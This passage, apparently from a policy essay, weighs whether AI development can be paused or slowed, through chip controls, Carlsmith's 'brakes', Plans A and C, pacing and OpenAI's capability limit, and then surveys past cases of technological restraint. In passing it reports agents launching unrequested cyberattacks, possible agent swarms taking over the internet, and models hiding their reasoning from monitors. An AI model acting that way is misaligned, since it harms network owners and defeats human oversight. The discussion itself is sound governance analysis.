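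Krueger says voters want his plan, and cites the defeats data centres suffered in the November elections. Those votes are weak evidence, because someone can oppose a local data centre over electricity bills alone. Polls are better evidence. He reports that most Americans, including 70% of Democrats, want US companies to pause on their own until Congress acts, despite Chinese competition. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. Politicians have changed their positions too. Senator Sanders, who in 2025 took AI's arrival for granted, introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

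The plan needs a choke point, and the supply of AI chips currently provides one. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the memory that goes with them, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Nobody can yet build a secret factory for frontier AI chips. But the choke point may not last. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers scattered across continents. Those models are small, but a method that worked at frontier scale would make large clusters less necessary and hidden ones easier to run.

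Governments must also be able to detect violations of a ban. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) describes a November 2026 panel at which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for a pause in frontier training, and the entrepreneur Max Hodak answered that a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". A ban on all training would take that, since anyone can train a small model on one computer. But advancing the frontier takes hundreds of thousands or millions of chips, and Krueger's team estimates that governments could locate more than 99.9% of existing chips.

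*AI breakout time* borrows another safeguard from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to ensure that cheating would take longer than others would need to respond. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if governments did not trust the monitoring, they might have to switch off their chips and let a rival's inspectors check. They would then also lose the income from existing AI, which would make a pause far more expensive.

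Agreement among governments is the condition most in doubt. Weinberg (2026), in *Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?*, quotes the question that Krueger's team set itself, which was whether a pause could last at least a decade if world leaders wanted one and were confident that others were pausing or would soon be caught. That is the version of Grace's game in which each player wants to copy the other. The team concluded that a pause could last that long. Its work shows how willing governments could stop, but gives no reason to think they are willing. Kahan (2026), in *Silicon Valley wants to rein in AI*, reported for the Israeli site ynet that in September 2026 President Trump refused to give up the American lead and Beijing accused the Americans of hypocritical Cold War tactics. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought a slowdown could be even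 harder to negotiate than the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties.

Grace would not insist on a treaty, because governments that each saw the danger might pass similar laws for their own reasons. But they would have to be very sure of the danger. Shulman thinks the US and Chinese governments could each stop their companies from building AI that might overthrow the government, but would need to be far more convinced of the danger to do so while the other was competing.

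## The view that influence is partial and strategy should follow from it

An engineer at Anthropic, the board of OpenAI, the US Congress and the Chinese government each control some of the decisions about AI that matter, but nobody controls them all. People who hold the third view therefore ask how far a particular person or organisation can change the chance of a better decision, and how much good that decision would do, rather than whether "we" can stop AI.

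Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, accepts in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that a successful international slowdown may be very unlikely. He thinks the decision to work for one still depends on how much the work raises the chance of success, what success would be worth, and what the same effort could achieve elsewhere. A campaign that raises the odds of a valuable treaty from 2% to 3% may do more good than one that is certain to win something trivial.

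### Building the brakes

Carlsmith names three abilities that people need in order to develop advanced AI safely:

- **Safety progress** is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely.
- **Risk evaluation** is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given kind of development involves.
- **Capability restraint** is the ability to steer and restrain development when safety requires it.

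Restraint matters because safety progress takes time. Some people admit that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only by slowing down, but still oppose slowing down. Carlsmith writes that this means "our plan is to die" in those scenarios.

He argues especially for "building the brakes", meaning gaining the option to stop in case stronger evidence shows that stopping is necessary. A government might, for example, find out where the large chip clusters are and give a regulator the power to refuse a training run, without refusing any yet. People who disagree about the danger could all support this, since someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely can still want the option to stop. It also eases Collingridge's dilemma a little, because early on a government can acquire a general means of stopping and then wait for better knowledge before deciding what to stop.

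Carlsmith prefers a standing system to a single long pause followed by a return to the race. The system would stop each new step until the developer shows that it is safe, which he calls red-lighting, and then let it go ahead, which he calls green-lighting. A system that can only red-light is simpler, but he thinks fewer governments would adopt it. It might also prevent the safety research that the delay was supposed to make time for.

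### How long a delay is worth having

Even if everyone obeys a delay, people keep dying of diseases that a safe superintelligence might cure, and civilisation still faces some risk of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Carlsmith discusses a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that counts only the interests of people alive today. In that model, a slowdown is usually worthwhile only if it lasts a few years at most, even if the initial risk from AI is as high as 99%, because the value of waiting depends on how fast the risk falls.

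Carlsmith's own figures support a longer delay. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which is 0.75%, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would remove both risks, another year of delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on whether one counts threats to civilisation or individual deaths. He thinks researchers could easily manage that for several years, though maybe not for decades.

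This reasoning also counts against advocates of a pause who would refuse to resume until someone had a formal proof of safety. They might wait for years while the risk from AI hardly fell and the other risks continued.

Enforcement limits the length of a delay too. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI performance has halved about every eight months, because algorithms keep improving. A secret project with a tenth of the compute of a paused leader needs a little over three halvings to catch up:

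log₂(10) × 8 months ≈ 27 months

It would need about four and a half years with a hundredth of the compute. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but AI that does research could speed it up. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition controlling compute could be reasonably confident of a few years, and perhaps decently longer. Krueger's team thought a pause could last at least a decade. The difference hardly matters for a plan that needs two years of safety research, but it could cause a plan that needs twenty to fail.

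### Restraint and concentrated power

Carlsmith's main worry about the harms of restraint is that it could concentrate power. He worries less about domestic regulation, because a regulator can approve a technology without owning it. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies aircraft without building any, and manufacturers still compete. An AI regulator could similarly review a company's safety case (its argument and evidence that the next step is safe) without sharing the company's secrets with rivals.

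Countries would find that separation much harder to maintain. An American company applying to an international body might have to reveal its methods to staff who were secretly working for China. If China also had a hidden AI project, every application could help that project catch up. Governments could avoid the problem by merging their AI work into a single project, or one dominant country could impose the rules on everyone else. Either arrangement would concentrate extraordinary power. Looking for secret work on algorithms would make this worse, because such work needs no conspicuous factory, so inspectors would have to watch people instead.

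An unrestrained race can also concentrate power in one company or government, and a slower race would leave more time to create checks on that power. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies and giving their powers an expiry date. He doesn't try to work out the net effect, and nobody could in general, because a pause that China and the United States both want is very different from one that either imposes by force.

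### Plans for different amounts of political will

The best plan for someone who expects a treaty may be a poor one for someone who expects a race. The AI Futures Project distinguishes several plans, which the blogger Scott Alexander sorts into two groups in *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026).

Plan A is a global pause, which he hopes would last decades. People can help it along by raising public awareness, educating politicians and preparing the technology to verify a treaty.

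Plan C is for a world in which nobody achieves that pause. The leading companies, if they take the danger seriously, stop together and use their joint lead over less careful rivals to do alignment research, then release their system just before the rivals catch up. Carlsmith calls this burning a lead. It requires careful companies to be well ahead, to have good safety teams and to keep their promise to stop.

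Alexander wants people to work as hard as they can for Plan A while staying ready for Plan C. He objects to SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), which tells careful companies to stop and their worried employees to quit whether or not the race continues without them. He thinks this gives up a real chance of carrying out Plan C while making Plan A little or no more likely.

The argument depends on how long the lead is. Alexander uses leads of two and six months as illustrations, but the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic's lead to be less than one month. A month of work with very advanced AI might still be valuable, but it would leave almost no time to recover from a mistake. Preserving Plan C is therefore worth much less than Alexander supposes if CA23's estimate is right.

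### Pacing and the race to the top

Amodei rejects a pause but believes that companies and governments can slow AI down. He gives three reasons to keep building AI: authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and it can be built safely. These are mostly reasons a pause would be undesirable. Only the first bears much on whether a pause is feasible, and it assumes that authoritarian states wouldn't join. Amodei also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be safe. So he thinks one company can stop, and his claim that a pause is infeasible must be about getting everyone to stop.

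Pacing asks less of each company. Developers would continue to train models, but would take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei's original plan had three steps, which different actors can take:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
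3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

A company can take the first step alone, and Anthropic has. The other steps face much the same problem as a pause, because somebody has to detect cheating and rivals have to believe that it will be detected. Pacing is easier than a pause, mainly because a company that complies still has a product to sell and so gives up less, but how much easier is unknown.

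Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed it, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compares the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The extra time would be worth less to someone who expects the important failures to appear only in much stronger models.

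His broader strategy is what he calls a race to the top. He argues that developers' choices change the chance that AI leads to disaster, so a careful company can lower that chance for the whole industry. Such a company competes for recruits on its safety practices, publishes techniques that others can adopt, and informs the public about risks so that society can oversee the industry better. CA23, which is otherwise severely critical, accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

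Amodei denies that the race to the top means building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. According to CA23, Anthropic does something close to this in practice, racing to build the most capable AI it believes it can control and planning to use up its lead afterwards. It is hard for outsiders to tell which description fits. Amodei says his strategy works better for a company in the lead, so a company that sincerely believes in the race to the top also has a reason to get ahead.

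### A limit relative to people

OpenAI made a different proposal on 30 November 2026 in *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It would limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new threshold of capability. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable.

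The proposed measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin reports that OpenAI calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ" and wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But a model could predict text extremely well and remain easy to monitor, while a somewhat weaker one might have learned to hide its reasoning. A perplexity limit would therefore need to be checked often against direct tests of whether people can monitor the models.

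Altman and Brockman don't say what the first limit would be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair description of the proposal so far, because no company could yet break the rule. But such a rule could constrain companies if outsiders set the threshold and judged whether a company had passed it. An earlier OpenAI text, *Governance of superintelligence*, was more specific. It discussed capping the yearly growth of frontier capability and suggested an international authority that could inspect systems and require audits.

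The journalist Frank Landymore joked in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) that it was a pity nobody was in a position to do something about AI's pace. OpenAI argues that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. That explains why Altman cannot slow the whole industry, but he has considerable influence over what OpenAI does until such rules exist.

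OpenAI also holds that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, which leaves open who would decide on society's behalf. The political theorist Hélène Landemore is a prominent advocate of citizens' assemblies, whose members are ordinary people chosen by lot, as jurors are. Such an assembly would suit the question of how much danger everyone should accept in return for cures or wealth, because engineers can estimate the danger of a model but have no special authority on how much of it others should accept. Unless a government or company promised beforehand to act on the assembly's conclusions, it would have roughly as much influence as an opinion poll of well-informed people.

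### Preparing society for what companies deploy

Some people are unlikely to change what AI companies build but can reduce the harm it does. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for making resilience central, by which they mean roughly society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely on making models safe or keeping them from people who would misuse them.

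They sort opinions on a chart with two axes, one for how seriously people take AI's potential and the other for how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. One corner holds people who believe superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, including many AI chief executives and, surprisingly, some of the industry's strongest critics. The opposite corner holds people who treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. They place themselves in a third corner, with people who expect AI to transform society but think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly this happens. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even technologies as transformative as electricity and the internet count as normal in this sense.

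Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through clinical trials that take years. Some people conclude from this that AI will change little, but Kapoor and colleagues ask how trials could become faster without becoming unsafe. Regulators and hospitals can work on that question without permission from any AI company.

The obstacles don't slow every use of AI equally, however. A hospital can take years to adopt a useful model, while an AI agent that attacks computer networks doesn't have to wait for anyone to adopt it. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be able to take over the internet. If he is right, defenders may have too little time to prepare, and slowing AI would be the best way to give them more. In Carlsmith's calculation, resilience also strengthens the case for restraint,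 because better protection against pandemics lowers the yearly risk people face while they wait and so makes a longer delay worthwhile.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that three actors each want to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. One is an engineer at a leading AI company, another is the company itself, and the last is the government of a large state. Each can put its effort into one of three plans. The value of a plan to an actor is

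expected reduction in risk = extra chance that the plan happens × reduction in risk if it does

The extra chance excludes whatever would have happened anyway. **Every number below is invented.** Reductions in risk are in percentage points.

| Plan | Reduction if it happens | Engineer | Company | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better monitoring of the company's models | 0.1 | 5% × 0.1 = **0.005** | 90% × 0.1 = 0.09 | 70% × 0.1 = 0.07 |
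| Six-month delay of the company's next model | 0.5 | 0.2% × 0.5 = 0.001 | 80% × 0.5 = **0.4** | 60% × 0.5 = 0.3 |
| International pause | 10 | 0.0001% × 10 = 0.00001 | 1% × 10 = 0.1 | 5% × 10 = **0.5** |

The engineer should work on monitoring, the company should delay its model, and the state should seek a pause. They could make these different choices even if they agreed completely about the dangers of AI. The engineer's choice isn't evidence that a pause is impossible, and the state would be wrong to copy it.

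The rankings change easily. If treaty talks were already under way and the engineer knew how to verify compliance, their work on the treaty might raise the chance of a pause by one in a thousand. That work would then be worth 0.01 points, twice as much as monitoring. The company's ranking depends most on whether rivals would take its place. If they did so quickly, and its delay reduced risk by only 0.1 points instead of 0.5, delaying would be worth 0.08 points and would drop from first place to last.

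Carlsmith's worry about power can change the state's ranking too. Suppose a pause would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 10 points but add 5 points of a comparably bad risk, such as permanent dictatorship. Its net benefit would be 5 points, and its expected value to the state would fall to 0.25, below the 0.3 for a delay.

Real estimates would be far less certain than these, and the most important ones would be the hardest to make. Nobody knows whether an engineer's chance of bringing about a treaty is one in a million or one in ten thousand, and the answer is a hundred times larger in the second case. The method is more useful for finding which assumption a plan depends on than for producing a final score.

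### Whether planning for small influence keeps it small

Critics can object that this view is self-defeating. If everyone concludes that they can't do much, everyone chooses modest actions, and larger changes never get enough support to become possible.

In the example, suppose a thousand engineers each do the calculation alone and choose to work on monitoring. Better monitoring reduces risk by at most 0.1 points, however many of them work on it. If all thousand instead asked the company together for a delay, and had a 60% chance of getting it, their request would reduce risk by an expected 0.3 points. Each engineer would have calculated correctly, but together they would have achieved at most a third of what they could have.

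This is a mistake in applying the method, and people can correct it by doing the calculation for any group that could realistically act together. They then have to estimate whether the others will join in, which is often the hardest part. But one person can sometimes make that more likely with little effort, by asking colleagues what they would sign instead of assuming they would refuse.

Expectations about rivals can also bring about what they predict. Carlsmith imagines two countries that could race to build superintelligence. For one of them, the risk of extinction is 50% if it builds first, 60% if its rival does and 10% if neither rushes. As in the third version of Grace's game, it does best to copy the other. Now suppose that a country which rushes always finishes first, and count only extinction. Holding back is then the safer choice if the chance *q* that the rival also holds back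 satisfies

10*q* + 60(1 − *q*) < 50, which means *q* > 20%

A government that estimated *q* at 10% would race, and its racing could lead the rival to race too. The threshold would be higher for a government that cared a great deal about which country won. Some governments may not believe in the danger at all, in which case no amount of trust would stop them from racing.

Judgements of feasibility have been wrong before. According to Alexander, people in AI safety generally thought until about 2023 that a global pause had a slim chance, so they prepared for a race. After ChatGPT drew public attention to AI, they rightly decided that the chance was better than they had thought. This shows that political will can change in ways planners don't foresee, though it doesn't show that their earlier pessimism had prevented a pause. Carlsmith cites the Allies' mobilisation of 60 to 80 million people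 in the Second World War as a sign of how much governments can do once they consider a threat serious enough.

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin (2026) makes a related criticism of Plan C. He accepts that the plan makes sense to those inside it, but thinks they have stopped looking for solutions that a large coalition could accept and started planning for a small group of good companies. To outsiders, the plan looks much like one made by people who just want their own side to win. Buterin judges behavior by whether the world would be better if everyone acted the same way. Plan C does badly on this test because any developer that trusts itself more than its rivals has the same reason to speed up.

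Alexander argues that if the race can't be stopped, careful companies should use their lead well. That is hard to dispute once the race really is unstoppable. But companies have to build a lead years earlier, while it is still uncertain whether the race can be stopped, and Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field. Some of the work on Plan C therefore makes Plan A harder, and employees who quit for the sake of Plan A may make Plan C harder.

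Other work avoids this conflict, such as building technology to verify where chips are and what they are doing. This technology would help a government enforce a treaty and would let companies check each other's promises during a short joint pause. Someone who thinks a treaty has only a 2% chance can spend a career on such tools without assuming the chance will stay at 2%.

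## What past attempts to stop technologies show

Strict determinists hold that people always end up deploying a technology that offers a large enough advantage. A few clear exceptions would refute this claim. But to estimate how likely the next attempt to stop a technology is to succeed, we also need to know how many attempts have failed.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of ethical objections or harms that would fall mainly on others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and reading, then study the promising ones. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint works, but it can't show how common restraint is.

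In March 2023, Jeffrey Heninger wrote up three cases, on nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine challenge trials, all under the title *Resisted Technological Temptation*. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists eleven more that nobody there had investigated, including the genetic engineering of humans.

In these studies, the one resisting the temptation is often a country. An American power company that declined to build a reactor in 1985 had little temptation to resist, because regulation had already made the reactor a bad investment. For someone who wants to prevent companies from deploying a technology, that still counts as a success, provided the company would have built the reactor without the regulation.

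### Nuclear power

Countries with access to the same reactors made different choices. France gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power, under a plan its government announced after the 1973 oil crisis without public or parliamentary debate. Italy held a referendum in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government called this a terrible mistake that had cost more than €50 billion and planned new reactors. In 2011, three months after Fukushima, 94% of voters rejected them. Germany also decided after Fukushima to give up nuclear power, and shut its last plants in April 2023.

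The cost of Germany's decision to close nuclear reactors is the easiest to estimate. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of them added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and that air pollution from the replacement power killed about 1,100 more people a year. The benefits, less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, were worth about $0.2 billion a year.

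Local protesters defeated a planned nuclear plant at Bodega Bay, California, in the early 1960s. The movement that grew from such fights never won a national ban on nuclear power, but the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s and took 2.4 times as long to build. Apart from two units in Georgia, no American reactor begun since 1978 has entered service.

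Heninger estimates what this cost by supposing that better rules would have let nuclear power replace coal for a fifth of American electricity, at a saving of $20 per megawatt-hour:

4 billion MWh × 20% × $20 = $16 billion a year

Cleaner air would also have prevented about 20,000 deaths a year. But if the reactors had replaced natural gas instead, they would have saved little money and prevented closer to 2,000 deaths a year. So the size of the temptation depends heavily on what else was available.

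Reactors might have lost to other technologies anyway. Noahpinion's *Let go of the nuclear retrofuture* argues that nuclear power never got much cheaper, while solar panels and batteries improved enormously. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023), by Heninger's colleague Rick Korzekwa, counters that technologies usually get cheaper as companies build more of them, and that reactors did so until about 1970. After that, regulation and protest reduced the number of plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply.

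Building a reactor in South Korea costs about a quarter of what it costs in the United States, which supports Korzekwa's argument. Opposition probably did prevent many American reactors in the 1970s and 1980s. It explains less about the decades since, when gas and then solar power became cheap.

Even long-standing restrictions can weaken when demand rises. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) argues that the push to find electricity for AI is undermining nuclear regulation. Italy's cabinet approved a bill in 2025 to allow nuclear reactors again.

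### Geoengineering

The form of geoengineering that Heninger studied would spray fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect some sunlight back into space. He estimates that it would directly cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and that, by mid-century, it would benefit the world by $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year. No country has tried it, even though the estimated benefits are about a thousand times the cost.

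Most climate scientists once considered solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, taboo, and this prevented much of the early research. Journals published only one or two papers a year on it before 2006, when Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric chemist, published an article that took the idea seriously. By 2009 there were more than 50 papers a year, but outdoor experiments remained rare. A British team cancelled one, SPICE, in 2012, partly because of a dispute over patents. Santa Clara University's *An Ethical Evaluation of Stratospheric Aerosol Injection* describes how environmental groups and indigenous peoples opposed another, Harvard's SCoPEx, a small balloon experiment planned for Sweden. The Swedish Space Corporation postponed it indefinitely in 2021, and Harvard abandoned it in 2024.

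Governments say they can't use geoengineering until experiments show it is safe, while opponents object to the experiments partly because nobody has shown that it is safe. A small group that blocks one experiment can therefore delay deployment for years.

But no single actor stood to gain anything close to those trillions. AI Impacts estimates that a large country would gain something on the order of $10 billion a year, because most of the benefit would go to everyone else. A coastal city could build sea walls for the same money or less. Oil companies would roughly break even and might face a backlash.

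The figures also depend on the method working. Heninger considers its risks much smaller than those of unchecked warming, but the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* describes models in which the method cools the planet unevenly and might leave a patch of warming over the North Atlantic. Korzekwa isn't surprised that nobody has deployed it, because the worst costs of warming are still to come and it would take effect within months or years. He finds the lack of research harder to explain. Geoengineering is therefore good evidence that scientists and campaigners can hold back research, but weaker evidence that anyone has resisted a strong temptation to deploy a technology.

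### Human challenge trials

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers vaccinate thousands of people and wait to see who catches the disease. In a challenge trial, they deliberately infect volunteers, which takes far fewer people and about two months. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 38,000 people in 166 countries volunteered for one. Researchers ran a COVID-19 challenge trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines based on ordinary trials.

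The main obstacle in the United States is the institutional review board, an ethics committee that must approve research on people. Congress created the system in 1974 after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated, and experiments that gave hepatitis to mentally disabled children at the Willowbrook School. Boards have good reason to be cautious even when people die because of the delay, since a board may become notorious for approving a harmful study but gets hardly any credit for approving one that leads to a great discovery.

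AI Impacts estimates that challenge trials could have brought vaccines forward by two months. It spreads the pandemic's cost to the United States, $10 trillion to $22 trillion, evenly over 25 months, so two months come to between $0.8 trillion and $1.8 trillion. The same method gives about 100,000 American deaths, while comparing death rates before and after vaccination gives only 20,000.

Even the estimate of two months saved may be too high. It assumes that researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020, but the same study gives eight months as the minimum preparation time. A team that started in January would have been ready in September and had results in November, the month Pfizer published the results of its ordinary trial. Much of the delay may therefore have come from practical preparation, such as growing the virus and finding a safe dose. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge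 Trials* cites a more optimistic study, which put the time saved at one to eight months.

Heninger thinks Pfizer or Moderna could have made billions of dollars in extra profit from an earlier launch. Korzekwa is less sure, because people would still have wanted vaccines two months later. Nobody stopped the vaccines, and ethics boards have approved dozens of challenge trials for other diseases, including malaria and cholera, so this is a case of delay and of steering research towards safer methods.

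### Recombinant DNA, supersonic airliners and CFCs

The best-known moratorium in science began in July 1974, when biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. They worried, for example, about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

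Researchers seem to have obeyed the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments, but it lasted only about seven months. Those who paused their work were mostly academics who would lose little by waiting. Hardly any industry existed yet. Genentech, one of the first companies to use the technique, was founded in 1976, and its human insulin, made in bacteria, reached patients in 1982. Asilomar shows that a profession can pause to write safety rules, but it is much weaker evidence that companies would stop selling a product while rules were written.

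In the 1960s the US government was paying Boeing most of the cost of developing a supersonic airliner. It also flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months in 1964 to find out whether people would tolerate the noise, and about a quarter of residents said they never could. Congress cut off the money in 1971 after a campaign over noise, pollution and cost. Two years later the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flight over land.

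Britain and France built Concorde anyway, and it flew from 1976 to 2003, but at full speed only over the sea. Only their own national airlines bought it, so Boeing's supersonic airliner might have failed commercially even without protest. But the US ban on supersonic flight over land had removed many of the most valuable routes. The ban remained in force for half a century, until President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration in June 2025 to repeal it.

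Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are the clearest case of people withdrawing a profitable technology that was already widely used. Manufacturers had put these gases in refrigerators and spray cans for decades when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. After scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Rich countries largely ended production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

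DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, fought regulation for years and then came to support international limits. It could sell the replacement chemicals, and a treaty would bind its rivals too. The treaty also survived cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the authorities there cracked down. Entrenchment, which Collingridge saw as the great obstacle to controlling a technology late, mattered less here because a refrigerator works nearly as well with a different gas.

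### Human cloning and embryo editing

In 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep. Dozens of countries have since banned cloning to produce a baby. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys by a similar method in 2018, so a human clone may well be possible, but nobody has credibly reported one. The United States has no federal ban, which suggests law isn't the only obstacle. Most attempts to clone animals fail, few people want to be cloned, and would-be parents usually have other ways to have a child.

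Editing an embryo's genes has a more obvious use, because it might prevent an inherited disease. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first babies born from edited embryos. His work broke with a strong consensus among scientists. He then served three years in prison for illegal medical practices, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*. Most countries effectively prohibit the procedure. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from reviewing any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, so nobody can lawfully run one in the United States.

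The table includes Italy, Germany and the United States separately because the same technology met a different fate in each.

| Technology | Who wanted it | What stopped it | How long | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, Italy | Power companies, some governments | Two referendums after accidents | Since 1987 | Halt |
| Nuclear power, Germany | Power companies | Protest, then a government decision after Fukushima | Decision in 2011, last closures in 2023 | Halt after decades of use |
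| Nuclear power, United States | Power companies | Costly safety rules, protest, later cheap gas | Since the late 1970s | Near halt to new plants, while old ones still run |
| Solar geoengineering | Some scientists, now start-ups | Scientific taboo, campaigns against experiments | Since 1974, weaker since 2006 | Delay so far |
| COVID-19 challenge trials | Volunteers, perhaps vaccine makers | Ethics rules, slow preparation | Months | Delay, with vaccines tested another way |
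| Recombinant DNA | Biologists | Their own moratorium, then guidelines | About seven months | Short delay, then steering |
| Supersonic airliners | Boeing, airlines, governments | Congress, noise rules, high costs | Overland ban from 1973, repeal ordered in 2025 | Halt for Boeing, steering for Concorde |
| CFCs | Chemical and appliance makers | A treaty, helped by substitutes | Since 1996 in rich countries | Halt after decades of use |
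| Human cloning | A few would-be parents and scientists | Bans, norms, poor safety, low demand | Since 1997 | Halt so far |
| Embryo editing | Some scientists and parents, now start-ups | Bans, prison, professional norms | Since before 2018 | Delay so far, with one known breach |

Italy's rejection of nuclear reactors and the withdrawal of CFCs are the strongest examples in the table of people stopping a technology. In the other cases, people mostly delayed the technology or changed how companies used it.

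### The start-ups of 2026

Companies are now investing in two of the technologies in the table, so both are becoming better tests of restraint than they were when mainly scientists wanted to pursue them.

Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American start-up, is developing reflective particles for geoengineering. Its October 2025 funding round was the largest ever for a company that aims to cool the Earth by spraying particles, according to *Global cooling startup raises $60M to test sun-reflecting technology* (Hiar and Mathiesen, 2025). By September 2026 the company had raised $75 million and wanted governments as customers, according to *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026). It is also seeking patents on the particles, and *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (E&E News) describes the patents as a key part of its business strategy.

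Stardust has not deployed anything, and its chief executive told Meyer (2025) that it would wait until governments authorised deployment. The company had planned to test its particles inside an aircraft in the stratosphere in April 2026, without releasing them. SRM360's *Stardust*, an entry in a public tracker of such experiments, lists no current plans for outdoor tests. The entry also describes earlier outdoor work with material such as the white smoke used in air shows. Stardust calls that work equipment checks, but SRM360 counts it as an experiment.

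Few rules would stop the company if it changed its mind. In April 2026 it published its own safety principles (Hiar, 2026, *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules*). Its business model is probably a stronger constraint. Everyone would get the cooling whether or not they paid for it, so only governments are likely to buy the service on a large scale, and they can refuse. But the investors may be less patient than the chief executive. The climate economist Gernot Wagner told Temple, in *How one controversial startup hopes to cool the planet*, that financial pressure could "drive the timelines".

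Make Sunsets, a two-person company, sells solar geoengineering without waiting for governments. It releases balloons filled with sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" to the public. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) demanded information from the company in April 2025, but Congress had passed no law solely about solar geoengineering, according to the EPA's *Government Action* page. The agency was still reviewing whether it had any authority to stop the balloons. Federal law did require anyone modifying the weather to report it at least ten days beforehand. Tennessee and Florida have passed their own bans. The EPA also stated that Mexico had banned Make Sunsets and later had to correct itself, according to Inside Climate News' *As EPA Rolls Back Regulations for Large Industrial Polluters*.

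By May 2025, Make Sunsets reported having put about 0.1 tons of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo put in roughly 15 million tons and cooled the planet by about half a degree. *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reported in December that the company had 13 months of cash left. If it closes for lack of customers, that will count as prevention only if the controversy drove them away.

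Research has become more respectable. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is spending £57 million on 26 projects between 2026 and 2029, including a few small outdoor experiments. The people who blocked SCoPEx delayed this kind of work by several years but haven't ended it.

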